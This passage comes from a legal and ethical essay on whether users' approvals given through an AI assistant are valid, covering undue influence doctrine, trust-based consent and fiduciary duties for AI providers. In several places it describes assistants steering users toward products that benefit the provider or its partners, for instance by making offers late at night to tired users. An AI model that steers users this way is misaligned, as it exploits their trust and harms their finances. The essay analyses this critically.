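- It asks her to choose the solicitor, and gives that solicitor the necessary information about her husband's finances.
- It passes on any suspicion that someone has misled her or that she isn't acting freely.
- It waits for a response from her, and for the solicitor's confirmation that she has had the explanation, before it lends.

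The bank doesn't have to find out whether the husband has actually misused his influence. Lord Bingham acknowledged that the protocol wouldn't eliminate the risk of coercion, but thought it would reduce the risk enough that a lender could properly go ahead.

A loan to a couple for their joint purposes doesn't normally trigger the protocol. Catherine Waller-Edwards's case fell between a joint loan and a guarantee. She met Nicholas Bishop, a property developer, in 2011. At the time she had a mortgage-free home worth £600,000 and savings of about £150,000, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). He persuaded her to exchange them for a property he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank thought the loan was mainly for a rental property and an existing mortgage, but it also required Bishop to pay off £25,000 on his car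 and £14,500 on his credit card.

The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, yet three successive courts held that the bank could enforce the mortgage because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The UK Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). The £39,500 for Bishop's own debts was only about a tenth of the loan, but it was more than trivial and she got nothing for it, so the bank should have followed the protocol. The court preferred a bright-line test to weighing up each loan, partly because a bank can apply it from the face of the transaction. A test that can be applied this way would also be useful to a merchant that knows only that Ana's assistant has sent it an order.

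### The assistant as adviser on its provider's own request

When a provider asks Ana for something through her assistant, it combines roles that the Etridge protocol is meant to separate. The provider decides when to ask and writes the request, the assistant summarizes the terms and advises her if she asks whether it's a good idea, and the provider or its partner benefits. A solicitor who bought a client's house while advising the client on the sale would be in a similar position, and courts would presume influence without evidence about that particular client.

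*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The effect was just as large when the experimenters said the chatbot belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less.

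These participants weren't long-term users, so the experiment can't show what two years of dependence would add. But it suggests that a line on the approval screen about the provider's partnership with the seller would do little to free Ana's judgement. The result for the better fund also means that a rule against all influence would deprive people of good advice. The law of undue influence avoids this by singling out transactions that call for explanation.

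The influencer is almost certainly the provider, since an assistant has no legal personality and no bank account through which to benefit. *Agency Law and AI* (2024) recommends treating AI systems as instruments of the people or companies behind them. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that existing doctrines allow courts to attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals. On either approach, the provider can't disown a recommendation on the ground that no employee wrote it.

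No court would currently add assistants to the list of relationships in which trust is presumed, so Ana would have to prove that she trusted hers with her affairs. She has a good case where her money is concerned, because the assistant has managed it for two years. Someone who signed up last week has a weak case, even if the assistant is their only source of information about a product. This is a gap in the view, because the newcomer also depends on the assistant for information.

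The data use involves only two parties, because the provider both influences the user and receives the permission. The savings transfer also involves a third party, the provider's partner. If the partner pays the provider to bring in customers, the provider looks much more like the partner's agent than a husband looks like his bank's agent. The partner would then be responsible for the provider's influence, whether or not it knew about it.

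Merchants that aren't in that position would need a rule about when to check, and the existing one doesn't fit well. In the High Court's *Robert Jewkes v Samuel Watson & Ors* (2025), a lender sued a brother and sister who, at 24 and 22, had agreed to pay $727,000 to take over their father's business debts. They had returned a blank signature page on his instructions. The judgment, citing a textbook, lists three features that bring a transaction within the Etridge rules: there are three parties, the relationship between guarantor and debtor is non-commercial, and the guarantor visibly gets nothing out of the transaction. A merchant could say that Ana's relationship with her assistant is commercial because she pays for it, and she would get a savings product for her money.

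The first of these arguments is weak in principle. Lord Nicholls exempted commercial relationships because people in business can look after themselves, and Ana isn't in business. A workable rule for assistants would put a merchant on inquiry when it gives the provider something for the sale and the amount is more than trivial for an ordinary household. The merchant knows both facts without learning anything about Ana. A shop that sells her a television at its usual price and pays the provider nothing could accept the order as it stands.

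Checking would be awkward, though, because Ana's assistant reads all her mail. If the savings company emails her a warning about the five-year lock-up, the assistant will probably summarize it and may draft her reply. In O'Brien, Lord Browne-Wilkinson wanted banks to meet the wife privately because people often don't read written warnings and husbands sometimes intercept them. The company would likewise have to reach Ana in some way that bypasses the assistant, such as a phone call.

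### Whether anyone has to have done wrong

An assistant may steer users without anyone intending it. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) say these services can use expertise and personal data to improve people's decisions, but they worry about the services' influence on users' choices. They point out that courts have generally applied undue influence to dealings between humans, whereas AI isn't sentient and pursues purposes that humans define, without understanding them. How serious an obstacle this is to applying the doctrine to AI depends on an old dispute about why courts set aside transactions made under undue influence.

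One account, associated with the legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin, is that courts set these transactions aside because the weaker party's consent was impaired. The other, associated with Rick Bigwood, is that they do so because the stronger party exploited the weaker one. *Taking the “Undue” Out of Presumed Undue Influence?*, a case note on Hammond, complains that the courts have never settled which account is right. Lord Nicholls clearly leaned towards exploitation in Etridge, where he said that undue influence means influence that someone has misused. The Court of Appeal leaned the other way a year later in Hammond, when it held that even unimpeachable conduct by Mrs Osborn wouldn't have saved the gift. In *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), it repeated that a court may set a transaction aside even if nobody could criticize the person who benefited.

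If approval is suspect because consent is impaired, an assistant's lack of intentions makes no difference. The validity of Ana's approval depends on whether she used independent judgement. Allcard already comes close to this view, since the influence there came mostly from vows and rules.

If approval is suspect because of misconduct, the provider must have done something wrong. The misconduct is easy to identify when the provider instructs the assistant to favour a partner's products. It is harder to identify when the provider trains the assistant to make suggestions that users accept, and the assistant learns to propose financial products late in the evening because tired people say yes. Gabriel and colleagues describe a related case, in which users become emotionally dependent on an assistant and open to manipulation without its developers intending it.

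Objective standards can avoid this problem. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* describes a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by standards that don't refer to a mental state. Gervais and Nay propose that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Under either approach, a court could use evidence of what an assistant recommended, and to whom, to find that its provider had preferred its own interests.

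The impaired-consent reading seems better for deciding whether an approval is valid, because the provider's good faith can't supply permission that Ana didn't give. The provider's misconduct matters more to whether it deserves blame or should pay compensation.

If the concern is impaired consent, an unexplained benefit to the trusted party is best treated as evidence of the problem rather than part of it. Ana's judgement is no more independent when the assistant suggests a charity that has no connection with the provider. The House of Lords held in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993) that a person who can prove undue influence doesn't also have to prove that the transaction was bad for them. But a presumption that depends on such a benefit misses many cases of impaired consent. If Ana's assistant proposes deleting ten years of family photographs to tidy her storage and she agrees out of habit,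 no presumption arises because nobody gains, although her consent may be just as impaired as when the provider benefits.

### Whether advice can free someone

Robert Stevens, a law professor at Oxford, thinks the protocol rests on a confusion. In *UKSC on undue influence*, an email discussion on the day of the Waller-Edwards judgment, Stevens (2025) argues that independent advice makes no difference to a person who is really under someone's influence. A wife in that position signs because she depends entirely on her husband, and a brief talk with a solicitor won't change that. She probably knows already that the deal is bad. If she goes ahead after hearing why she shouldn't, this is probably the best indication the lender will ever get that she isn't deciding freely.

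Stevens thinks advice only makes sense as protection against lies about the terms, which is what Mrs O'Brien needed. Stevens also doubts that anyone knows whether this protection is worth what borrowers will pay solicitors for it.

The barrister Matthew Hoyle replied in the same discussion that some people agree to bad transactions because they naively assume the other party has their interests at heart, and that timely advice from an outsider can show them otherwise. Hoyle had seen such relationships in practice, but he conceded that advice often fails within families and that, on a cynical view, the protocol gives banks an easy way to defeat claims.

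Hoyle and Stevens seem to be right about different people. Hoyle's reply works for users who are informationally dependent. If Ana agreed to the savings transfer because the assistant was her only source, ten minutes with someone who knows about savings products could well change her mind. Stevens's objection is much stronger for a user who confides in an assistant every evening and can't bear to turn it down. Practical dependence is a third case, because an adviser can tell Ana that the data terms are poor but can't run her household while she looks for another service.

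Lord Nicholls had left room for this by treating whether advice had an "emancipating effect" as a question of fact. So a provider shouldn't be able to count advice as proof of a free decision merely because the user received it. If an independent adviser tells Ana plainly that the transfer is against her interests, and she approves it an hour later but can't give a reason, the provider has more cause for suspicion than before the advice. She might still have a good reason, but Stevens's point about persistence gives the provider grounds to stop and ask her.

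### What the presumption means for Ana

Ana's approval of the $40 renewal is valid. She trusts the assistant, but paying for a subscription she already has is as ordinary as paying a solicitor's reasonable fee, so it needs no explanation. This could change if the provider took a commission on renewals and the assistant asked her to approve one every few days. Each renewal would be too small to question, but the total might be large enough, just as the court treated Pritler's four cheques as a single gift.

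The $18,000 transfer is suspect. Ana relies on the assistant to manage her money, the provider's partner gains, and people don't lock up their savings for five years just because an assistant mentions it. The provider would have to show that she decided freely. Her fingerprint wouldn't show this, and a clear explanation from the assistant wouldn't be enough on its own. It would help a great deal if she had discussed the terms with a friend who works in a bank before going ahead. If the assistant had recommended the same product from a company that gave the provider nothing, her approval would be much less suspect, even if she understood the product no better.

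Her approval of the data use is suspect too, although the provider has a reasonable argument against this. Lord Nicholls declined to treat wives' guarantees as suspicious in general, because wives often have good reasons to support a husband's business. The provider could say that users likewise have good reasons to help improve an assistant they depend on. That might explain why Ana would approve training, but not why she would want the provider to use two years of private conversations to sell her things. The request combines a use that may benefit both of them with one that mainly benefits the provider, much as Waller-Edwards's mortgage combined joint borrowing with Bishop's car loan. By the Supreme Court's reasoning, the shared benefit wouldn't excuse the provider from checking that Ana had freely agreed to the use that mainly benefits the provider.

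## The view that relying on a trusted adviser is compatible with valid approval

Most people sign the tax return their accountant prepares after checking little more than the total. They couldn't explain how the accountant, who is paid for the work, reached it, yet hardly anyone would call the signature invalid. A defender of autonomous authorization could say that the client understands enough, and an English judge could say that a reasonable fee needs no explanation. A simpler explanation is that the client decided to trust the accountant, and that this is a good way to decide. If so, Ana's two years of relying on her assistant don't by themselves count against her approval, and may even count in its favour.

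### Trust in place of information

BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor* discusses an article by two Danish researchers, Kongsholm and Kappel, who defend this way of deciding, known as trust-based consent. They argue that under appropriate conditions it is "not morally inferior to informed consent". They believe consent serves autonomy and voluntariness and guards against manipulation and exploitation, and that trust-based consent can do all of this at least as well as informed consent.

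The argument about autonomy starts from everyday life. People often accept a proposal because they trust whoever is making it, even when their well-being is at stake and they know little about what the proposal involves. In the right circumstances nobody calls this irresponsible, and people who decide this way can reasonably expect things to go well. Joining a medical study is similar in the relevant respects, so agreeing to join out of trust should be no less prudent.

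Information may not protect the other values any better. A threat makes consent involuntary no matter how much the victim knows. A good salesman can manipulate a customer using only true statements, and a desperate person can read every line of an exploitative contract and still sign it.

But the "appropriate conditions" matter a lot, because Kongsholm and Kappel require the trusted person or institution to be trustworthy. Unlike trust, information offers some protection against a dishonest adviser. If Ana reads that the savings product locks up her money for five years, she can turn it down whatever the provider's motives are.

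This difference shrinks when the information comes from the same adviser. In *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, Segerdahl points out that people would hardly believe what researchers tell them without some trust, and so treats trust and information as two dimensions of the same consent. Researchers can show that they deserve trust by explaining a study carefully, and a participant may then say they have heard enough.

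A doctor who replied to Segerdahl objected that trust in a doctor's care is no basis for joining a trial, because the trial may not be best for the patient. Similarly, Ana trusts her assistant to keep her household running, which isn't the same as trusting its provider to choose her investments.

*All you Need is Trust?* describes how trust-based consent can work, using interviews with people in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka whom researchers had asked for genetic samples for a biobank. Many knew that they didn't fully understand the research and agreed anyway. But they were careful about whom they trusted. Criminals had reportedly got into local homes by posing as researchers, and participants wanted to see identity cards and find out about the institute. One participant, Amal, asked a doctor about the programme, and another, Saumya, discussed it with a cousin whom the researchers had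 also approached.

The interviewers concluded that such consent can be valid if the decision to trust is itself informed and the researchers deserve that trust. They made an exception for participants who wrongly expected to benefit personally. Trust doesn't correct a false belief, though it can make up for missing knowledge. The group was small, so the interviews are better evidence that people can trust carefully than that they usually do.

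### Trustworthiness as something to know

Trust-based consent seems to conflict with the common requirement that people understand what they agree to. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* divides this requirement into understanding a basic description of the action and understanding its context, meaning its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. *Trustworthiness as information* (2023) replies that either kind of information can be enough on its own, and that a third kind, trustworthiness, can be too.

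The argument compares consent with delegation, which also changes what another person may do. Suppose you appoint a lawyer to settle a dispute. You don't know what terms she will accept or what risks they carry. You appoint her because of what you know about her, and she doesn't wrong you by signing a settlement you haven't seen. If knowing that she is trustworthy is enough for delegation, it's hard to see why it could never be enough for consent.

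This standard is stricter than it may seem. If trustworthiness counts as information, the validity of Ana's approval depends on what she knows about her assistant, not on how warmly she feels towards it. A con artist's victim trusts him without having this kind of information.

On Dougherty's view, as on Millum and Bromwich's, people who ignore a clear disclosure can still give valid consent. Those who try to understand it and fail can still accept the risk if they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. For example, a patient who can't follow the pharmacology can agree to "a large chance of minor side effects".

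However, Dougherty thinks people must know certain facts for their consent to be valid. In one example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter, and they share no language. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis, while waiting for engineers carries a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse and kill them. The medic gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty considers this consent invalid, even though the medic did everything possible, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic then has to act in the refugee's best interests.

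Suppose the refugee has known the medic for years and has good reason to trust them. The 2023 proposal then gives some reason to accept the thumbs-up, but Dougherty's account, which seems closer to the truth, doesn't. The refugee has reason to believe that the medic is competent and means well, but not that the medic knows whether the refugee would rather risk paralysis or death. An adviser can supply facts that a person lacks, but has to learn the person's priorities from that person. Ana's assistant has an advantage over the medic because it has read two years of her messages, and it could also ask whether she is likely to need the $18,000 in the next five years.

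In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues that ignorance leaves a person's autonomy intact but can still undermine their consent, which has stricter requirements. If so, consent based on trust could be invalid even if Kongsholm and Kappel are right that trusting someone is an autonomous way to decide.

### Deciding with other people's help

In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) make the more ambitious claim that support from others is part of deciding for oneself. They object to the idea that other people should supply the facts and then leave a patient to decide alone, because people seldom think without help from others. In a couple, for example, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the bills. In experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, people believed they understood how everyday mechanisms worked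 until someone asked for an explanation. Keil suggests that people know others understand zips and flush toilets and mistake this shared knowledge for their own, so they aren't simply overconfident.

Wilkinson and Levy extend this to values. Someone may be sure that she values equality but unable to say what it requires when it conflicts with something else. She works this out by talking to people she trusts and deferring to some of them. If her doctor keeps those people out of the discussion to make sure the decision is her own, it may express her values less well. On Wilkinson and Levy's alternative, which they call scaffolded autonomy, the friends she consults do some of the thinking as well as giving her material to think about.

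Wilkinson and Levy think a decision can be someone's own even if they wouldn't have made it without a particular influence. Ana would never have moved her savings if the assistant hadn't suggested it, but on their view this doesn't show that the decision wasn't hers. Guidance nearly always changes some of our decisions, so they think we should look at what kind of guidance it is and what place it has in the person's life.

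Wilkinson and Levy don't accept every kind of guidance. The people she defers to should share her values and respect her enough to listen to her. She also needs "epistemic vigilance", a mostly unconscious sensitivity to signs that a source is incompetent or ill-disposed towards her, or that what it tells her is implausible. Wilkinson and Levy admit that scaffolds are hard to tell from harmful influences. The same parents might help one patient think and pressure another, and doctors rarely know their patients well enough to tell which is happening. So this account shows only that Ana's reliance could be part of her autonomy.

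The account also gives a reason to worry about some dependent users. Wilkinson and Levy want doctors to encourage patients to talk to the people they usually think with, for example by letting them take the consent form home. If Ana used to ring her sister about money and now asks only the assistant, she has replaced one scaffold with another and lost someone who might have noticed a problem with the assistant's advice.

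### Language models in medical consent

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, apply scaffolded autonomy to large language models in a four-phase procedure for consent to an operation. A doctor first discusses the patient's goals and values and introduces a consent app. The patient then talks to the app whenever they like, asking about the operation and working out what matters most to them. The app writes a report for the doctor on the patient's questions, concerns and apparent gaps in understanding. Finally, the doctor goes over those gaps with the patient and confirms their consent.

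This could help patients who don't ask questions because they are afraid of wasting a doctor's time. Allen and colleagues also suggest that more patients might refuse treatment, since they would feel less social pressure saying no to an app. They leave testing this to future studies.

They also concede many limits. Patients might click through the app as they do with terms and conditions, or accept its guidance uncritically because of automation bias. A text-based system can't detect when someone is upset. The order of its questions could suggest a particular trade-off between living longer and living better. Commercial interests could steer patients towards lucrative treatments, even unintentionally, through biased training data.

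Steering would also be hard to detect. If patients who used the app chose differently from those who didn't, the app might have pushed them, or it might have helped them understand their options. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the quality of the decision, for example whether patients can explain it in terms of their own values and whether they stick to it on reflection.

Another worry is "autonomy atrophy", which resembles the gradual substitution that Xu and colleagues describe. Allen and colleagues compare it to Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken people's memories. They argue that the benefits of writing outweighed this loss, so we should judge how well a person and their tools do together. This is a good reply about most skills, but it is less reassuring about the skill of checking the tool. Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant can make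 recommendations that serve its provider, and Ana may be losing the ability she would need to notice this.

The procedure begins and ends with a doctor, whom the patient can ask about anything the app told them. Ana's approvals include only the middle step, the exchange with an assistant. If the procedure works well in hospitals, that would be evidence for combining assistants with independent human advice, but much weaker evidence for using assistants alone.

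*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested what the British public would think of consent through such an app. Its 376 participants read about Robin, who needs an operation to remove a gallbladder. They all saw the same transcript of a consent conversation, written by GPT-4. The researchers told each participant, at random, that Robin had talked to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an app called Consent-GPT. The human conversations took ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while Robin could use the app at any time in the two weeks before it. In every version the surgeon checked the consent before operating.

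| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Strongly agreed that it was valid | 86% | 89% | 63% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 97% | 93% | 60% |

Most participants thus accepted the app's version as valid, but they rated it significantly lower and liked it much less. The app used the same words and gave Robin more time, so the difference probably came from who or what was speaking. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' trust in medical advice averaged 8.4 for their doctors and 4.1 for a specialized medical AI. Participants were also somewhat more willing to say that Robin could justifiably sue after a complication if the app had handled the conversation, but whether anyone had warned Robin about the complication mattered much more.

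*Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* found that participants also accept consent based on fairly general information. They rated a donor's consent 6.5 out of 7 when she received specific information about the research, 5.8 when she received broad information, and 4.9 when she received none.

These results suggest that ordinary ideas about valid consent allow for AI advice and incomplete information. They can't show whether such consent *is* valid, because the public could be too lenient. Robin's case is also easier than Ana's, since a surgeon checked the outcome and the app wasn't selling anything.

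### Handing a decision over

Some people want to hand over the decision itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of patients letting a doctor do whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. They more readily accept what the encyclopedia calls "waiveable waivers", in which the doctor decides unless the patient asks to take over again. The usual defence of waiving consent is that informed consent is a right and not a duty. If the right exists to serve people's autonomy, they should be able to set it aside autonomously.

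A revocable waiver is easier to defend because the patient keeps her authority and can withdraw her permission if she changes her mind or learns something new. Under an irrevocable waiver, her later refusals would have no effect. This is why many people think nobody can validly agree to become a slave or to join a trial they can't leave. Similarly, voters elect representatives to make decisions for them but can't sign away their right to vote.

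A blanket permission also has unclear limits. Dougherty imagines Taylor asking Cameron for permission to do something surprising, and Cameron agreeing. If Taylor then punched Cameron, Cameron could fairly complain of never having agreed to that, even though the punch was a surprise. The permission covers only the sorts of thing Cameron implicitly had in mind. If Ana tells her assistant to "handle my money", she probably has bills in mind, and perhaps transfers between her own accounts, but not a five-year investment with the provider's partner.

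Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as appointed fiduciaries*, propose a formal version in which patients who don't want the burden of deciding transfer decision-making authority to a medical professional. Davies adds that this would be voluntary and that patients could take the authority back at any time. Similarly, *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* proposes that patient and doctor jointly decide where the doctor's role falls between adviser and agent. Ana and her assistant may never have discussed its role in this way. If it began by reminding her about bills and gradually came to pay them, she might never have decided to appoint it. She came closest when she deliberately set its standing permissions.

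The encyclopedia also describes an argument that people who know they understand very little can still give valid consent if they withhold judgement on what they don't understand or want to go ahead anyway. According to this argument, people can't allow for a false belief, because it seems true to them, but people who are aware of what they don't know can ask questions, wait, or decide to rely on an adviser.

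Ana has a better claim to have given valid approval if she approves the transfer after telling the assistant, "I don't understand this product, but I trust you," than if she approves it because she thinks the savings product is an ordinary account. She sounds more careless in the first case, but she isn't mistaken about what she is doing. By Dougherty's standard, she would still need a rough idea of how much she could lose and what else she could do with the money.

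### When the assistant vouches for itself

Ana's trust in the assistant supports her approval only if she would trust it less if it were less trustworthy. If she has also handed over the decision, she must have done so freely and have a real way to take it back. These conditions are harder to meet when much of what she knows about the assistant comes from the assistant itself.

Informational dependence undermines the first condition most. Suppose one assistant always acts in Ana's interest, and another does so except when its provider stands to gain a lot. Both would have paid her bills correctly for two years, so this record gives her no reason to think she has the first rather than the second. The record is good evidence about how her assistant handles bills, because mistakes would have led to late fees and angry phone calls. It is little evidence about how the assistant handles savings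 products whose faults may take five years to appear. Asking the assistant whether she can trust it with her savings wouldn't help, because both would say yes. Informational dependence is therefore a serious problem for this view, even though the view is meant to defend people who decide without much information.

Amal and Saumya avoided this problem by asking people outside the research team. The signs of trustworthiness that an institution itself displays are weaker evidence. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* discusses five that are common in health research: consent, anonymization, public engagement, openness and accountability. An untrustworthy institution could imitate several of them, though real accountability is harder to fake because it involves outsiders.

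Patients rarely investigate their surgeons, but their trust can still be well founded because colleagues, licensing bodies and courts do some of the checking. Ana could trust her assistant on similar grounds if independent testers had examined whether it favours its provider's partners and she had heard the result from someone other than the assistant.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues that trust comes with the proviso that the trusted party's relevant actions and motives can be made transparent to the person who trusts them. This suggests a test that doesn't require Ana to investigate anything. The provider could ask whether she would still rely on the recommendation if she saw everything the provider knew about it, including what the partner pays. If she wouldn't, the provider can't use her trust to justify the transfer.

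The requirement that Ana hand over decisions freely raises a problem of timing. On her first day she could easily have refused to hand anything over, but she had no experience with the assistant on which to base her choice. Two years later she has that experience, but refusing may be harder because she needs the service or has become attached to it. A waiver she gave freely at the start still counts as freely given, but it probably covers only the tasks she could foresee then.

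A user's ability to stop relying on the assistant is the condition most likely to hold even when she is dependent on it, because she has that ability whatever the assistant tells her. She can stop if she can change a setting, and she or another service can take over without missing a mortgage payment. Practical dependence makes stopping harder, and emotional dependence may make her unwilling to try. But even if stopping is easy, being able to do it won't protect her if she never hears anything that would make her want to.

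### What trust can permit in Ana's case

Ana can validly approve the $40 renewal on trust, without reading the request. The assistant has paid her bills correctly for two years, which is good evidence that it can handle this kind of task, and a mistake would cost little. She could also validly give it standing permission for renewals under $50, as long as she can easily cancel that permission.

Her approval of the $18,000 transfer is invalid if she believes she is moving the money to an ordinary account. If she knows that she doesn't understand the product but has a rough idea of the possible loss and the alternatives, her approval could be valid on this view, though not under autonomous authorization. She would still need outside evidence that the assistant is trustworthy when its provider profits, and two years of paid bills don't provide it. Without such evidence, her approval is invalid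 on this view even if the assistant happens to be loyal. Revoking the assistant's authority afterwards wouldn't unlock the money.

The data use is most like the Colombo biobank, where people trusted the researchers and so allowed future research they couldn't foresee. But their trust had limits. Participants expected the research to benefit other people, and one of them, Gayani, thought it would be unfair if someone sold the resulting cures. Ana might similarly trust the provider to use her conversations to improve the assistant. On this view, her approval of training could be valid if she had independent grounds for that trust and could withdraw without losing the service. Having her mail answered for two years gives her no such grounds for letting the provider use those conversations to sell her things, so her single yes to both uses is not valid approval of the tailored offers.

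## The view that duties on the provider should replace reliance on approval

Under the three views so far, Ana's provider should do more to obtain valid approval, by explaining the savings product better, sending her to an outside adviser, or giving her independent evidence that the assistant deserves her trust. Supporters of a fourth view doubt that this will work for people who can't judge what the assistant puts in front of them. They would protect these people by limiting what a provider may ask for or do. Food safety law similarly bans shops from selling spoiled meat, so customers don't have to test it.

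### Consent as a guard against abuse

The view has roots in the theory of consent. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill offer an alternative to the idea that consent matters because it expresses a patient's autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend consent requirements as a safeguard against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. Jacobs adds that, on their account, consent waives important ethical requirements in limited ways and particular contexts. Those requirements therefore provide most of the protection, and consent makes exceptions to them. If users can't judge the exceptions they grant, an obvious remedy is to allow fewer exceptions.

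O'Neill's own test is hard to meet when the user is dependent. *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes her as requiring that patients are neither coerced nor deceived, and also that they "can judge that they are not coerced or deceived". She wants them to have easy access to more information than they are first given. The article argues that practitioners of alternative medicine can fail this test even if they never lie, because their patients couldn't tell if they did. Ana is in a similar position with the savings product, since any further information would come from the assistant.

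Consent also does little to protect people from technical risks. Ana's consent to training, for example, doesn't make the provider's servers more secure. Ethicists have noticed the same problem with large collections of medical data. In *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, Wiertz and Boldt (2022) describe an argument about biobanks, which store samples and data for many future studies. According to this argument, the main risk to donors is that their information gets out, and this depends much more on the biobank's security rules than on any particular study. Telling donors about each study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to inform them of the risk. *A critique of the regulation of data science in healthcare research* reports the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' conclusion that requiring researchers to either obtain consent or anonymize data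 doesn't guarantee protection.

Wiertz and Boldt accept the point about risk but reply that this argument reduces self-determination to avoiding harm. Donors may also want to choose which research they support. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* gives the example of people who want to avoid contributing to the marginalization of certain groups. Even if the provider had perfect security, Ana could care about what her conversations help to build.

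### What a fiduciary owes

Fiduciary law is the most developed set of duties for relationships like Ana's. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* notes that courts and scholars have never agreed on a definition, but that fiduciary relationships share some features: one person has power and discretion over another's interests, usually because of special expertise, and the other depends on and trusts them. Lawyers, doctors, trustees and company directors are all fiduciaries. Power alone doesn't make someone a fiduciary, since employers have a lot of power over their staff but aren't their fiduciaries.

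In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) distinguishes four duties:

- Loyalty forbids fiduciaries to put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the client's. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from breaches this duty even if the venture succeeds.
- Care requires competent and informed judgement. Fiduciaries must also find out what they need to know, so they can't plead ignorance of something they could have discovered.
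- Good faith limits the purposes for which fiduciaries may use their authority. A trustee who earns good returns still breaches this duty if she manages the money to advance her ideological commitments.
- Candour requires fiduciaries to tell the client the material facts, both at the start and when those facts change.

A judge deciding a case of undue influence looks at how a person came to agree, but a fiduciary can breach their duties before the client has agreed to anything. This makes fiduciary duties an attractive way to protect users whose agreement is weak evidence of a decision.

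Duties on the provider also help with a problem for trust-based consent. Ana can't tell from two years of correctly paid bills whether her assistant stays loyal when its provider stands to gain from disloyalty. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents are not ready* that fiduciary duties and accountability mechanisms let people trust their agents even when they can't oversee them closely. A regulator with the power to punish the provider could inspect the assistant's training, even though Ana still couldn't.

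### Three proposals for assistants

Three works from 2026 propose applying fiduciary duties to the companies behind AI systems, and they differ on what triggers the duties.

Lange thinks the duties arise when a provider undertakes to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on that undertaking. A provider can give the undertaking by building an assistant that seems attentive to users and concerned for them, even if the contract disclaims any such promise. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is meant for advice or support, if it invites personal disclosure, and if the provider designs it for long use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three conditions once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information, so Ana's provider would clearly owe her the duties.

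Under Lange's version of loyalty, a provider must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgement, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. This rule is demanding for AI because a provider that trains its assistant to keep users engaged builds its own interest into what the assistant tells them, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users, and having outsiders review the training.

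The duty of care would require the provider to look across its users for gradual harms that no single user could notice. In Ana's case, this might include checking whether people accept more products from the provider's partners the longer they have had the assistant. Candour would require the provider to give notice, with reasons, before making material changes to the assistant. Lange intends these duties as a standard for how companies organize themselves, not as grounds for individual lawsuits.

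In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it gives a conversational agent a human-like design that makes it behave like a personal adviser. The agent would have to act in users' best interests, protect what they tell it, and be open about conflicts of interest. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the agent would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans, perhaps at the top of its message. If a conflict was serious enough, the agent could decline to answer. Disclosure is probably the weakest part of this proposal, because the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment steered people just as effectively after they learned of the bank's interest.

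More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the idea never took hold in law. Marks argues that platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and vulnerability based on trust. People who scroll through a social network haven't appointed it to do anything for them. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and this marketing cultivates all three.

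Whether a provider owes fiduciary duties would then depend on how it markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. The system's own speech can create the duty, so if Ana's assistant told her it would look after her savings, the provider might owe her loyalty over them even if its advertising mentioned only email. Loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance. The provider would also owe her confidentiality and competence suited to what the system was built to do. It couldn't escape these duties through boilerplate terms of service.

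Erickson's and Marks's triggers could both protect a new user who knows nothing about a product except what the assistant has told them. The law of undue influence gives this person little protection. It is less clear whether Lange's account would protect them, because it covers reliance that develops over extended use.

Marks thinks courts can start recognizing these duties now, without legislation. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that judges are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, because an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to impose one, beginning with fields like health care and finance. Their argument doesn't quite answer Marks, since judges also recognize fiduciary relationships outside agency law based on the facts of each case.

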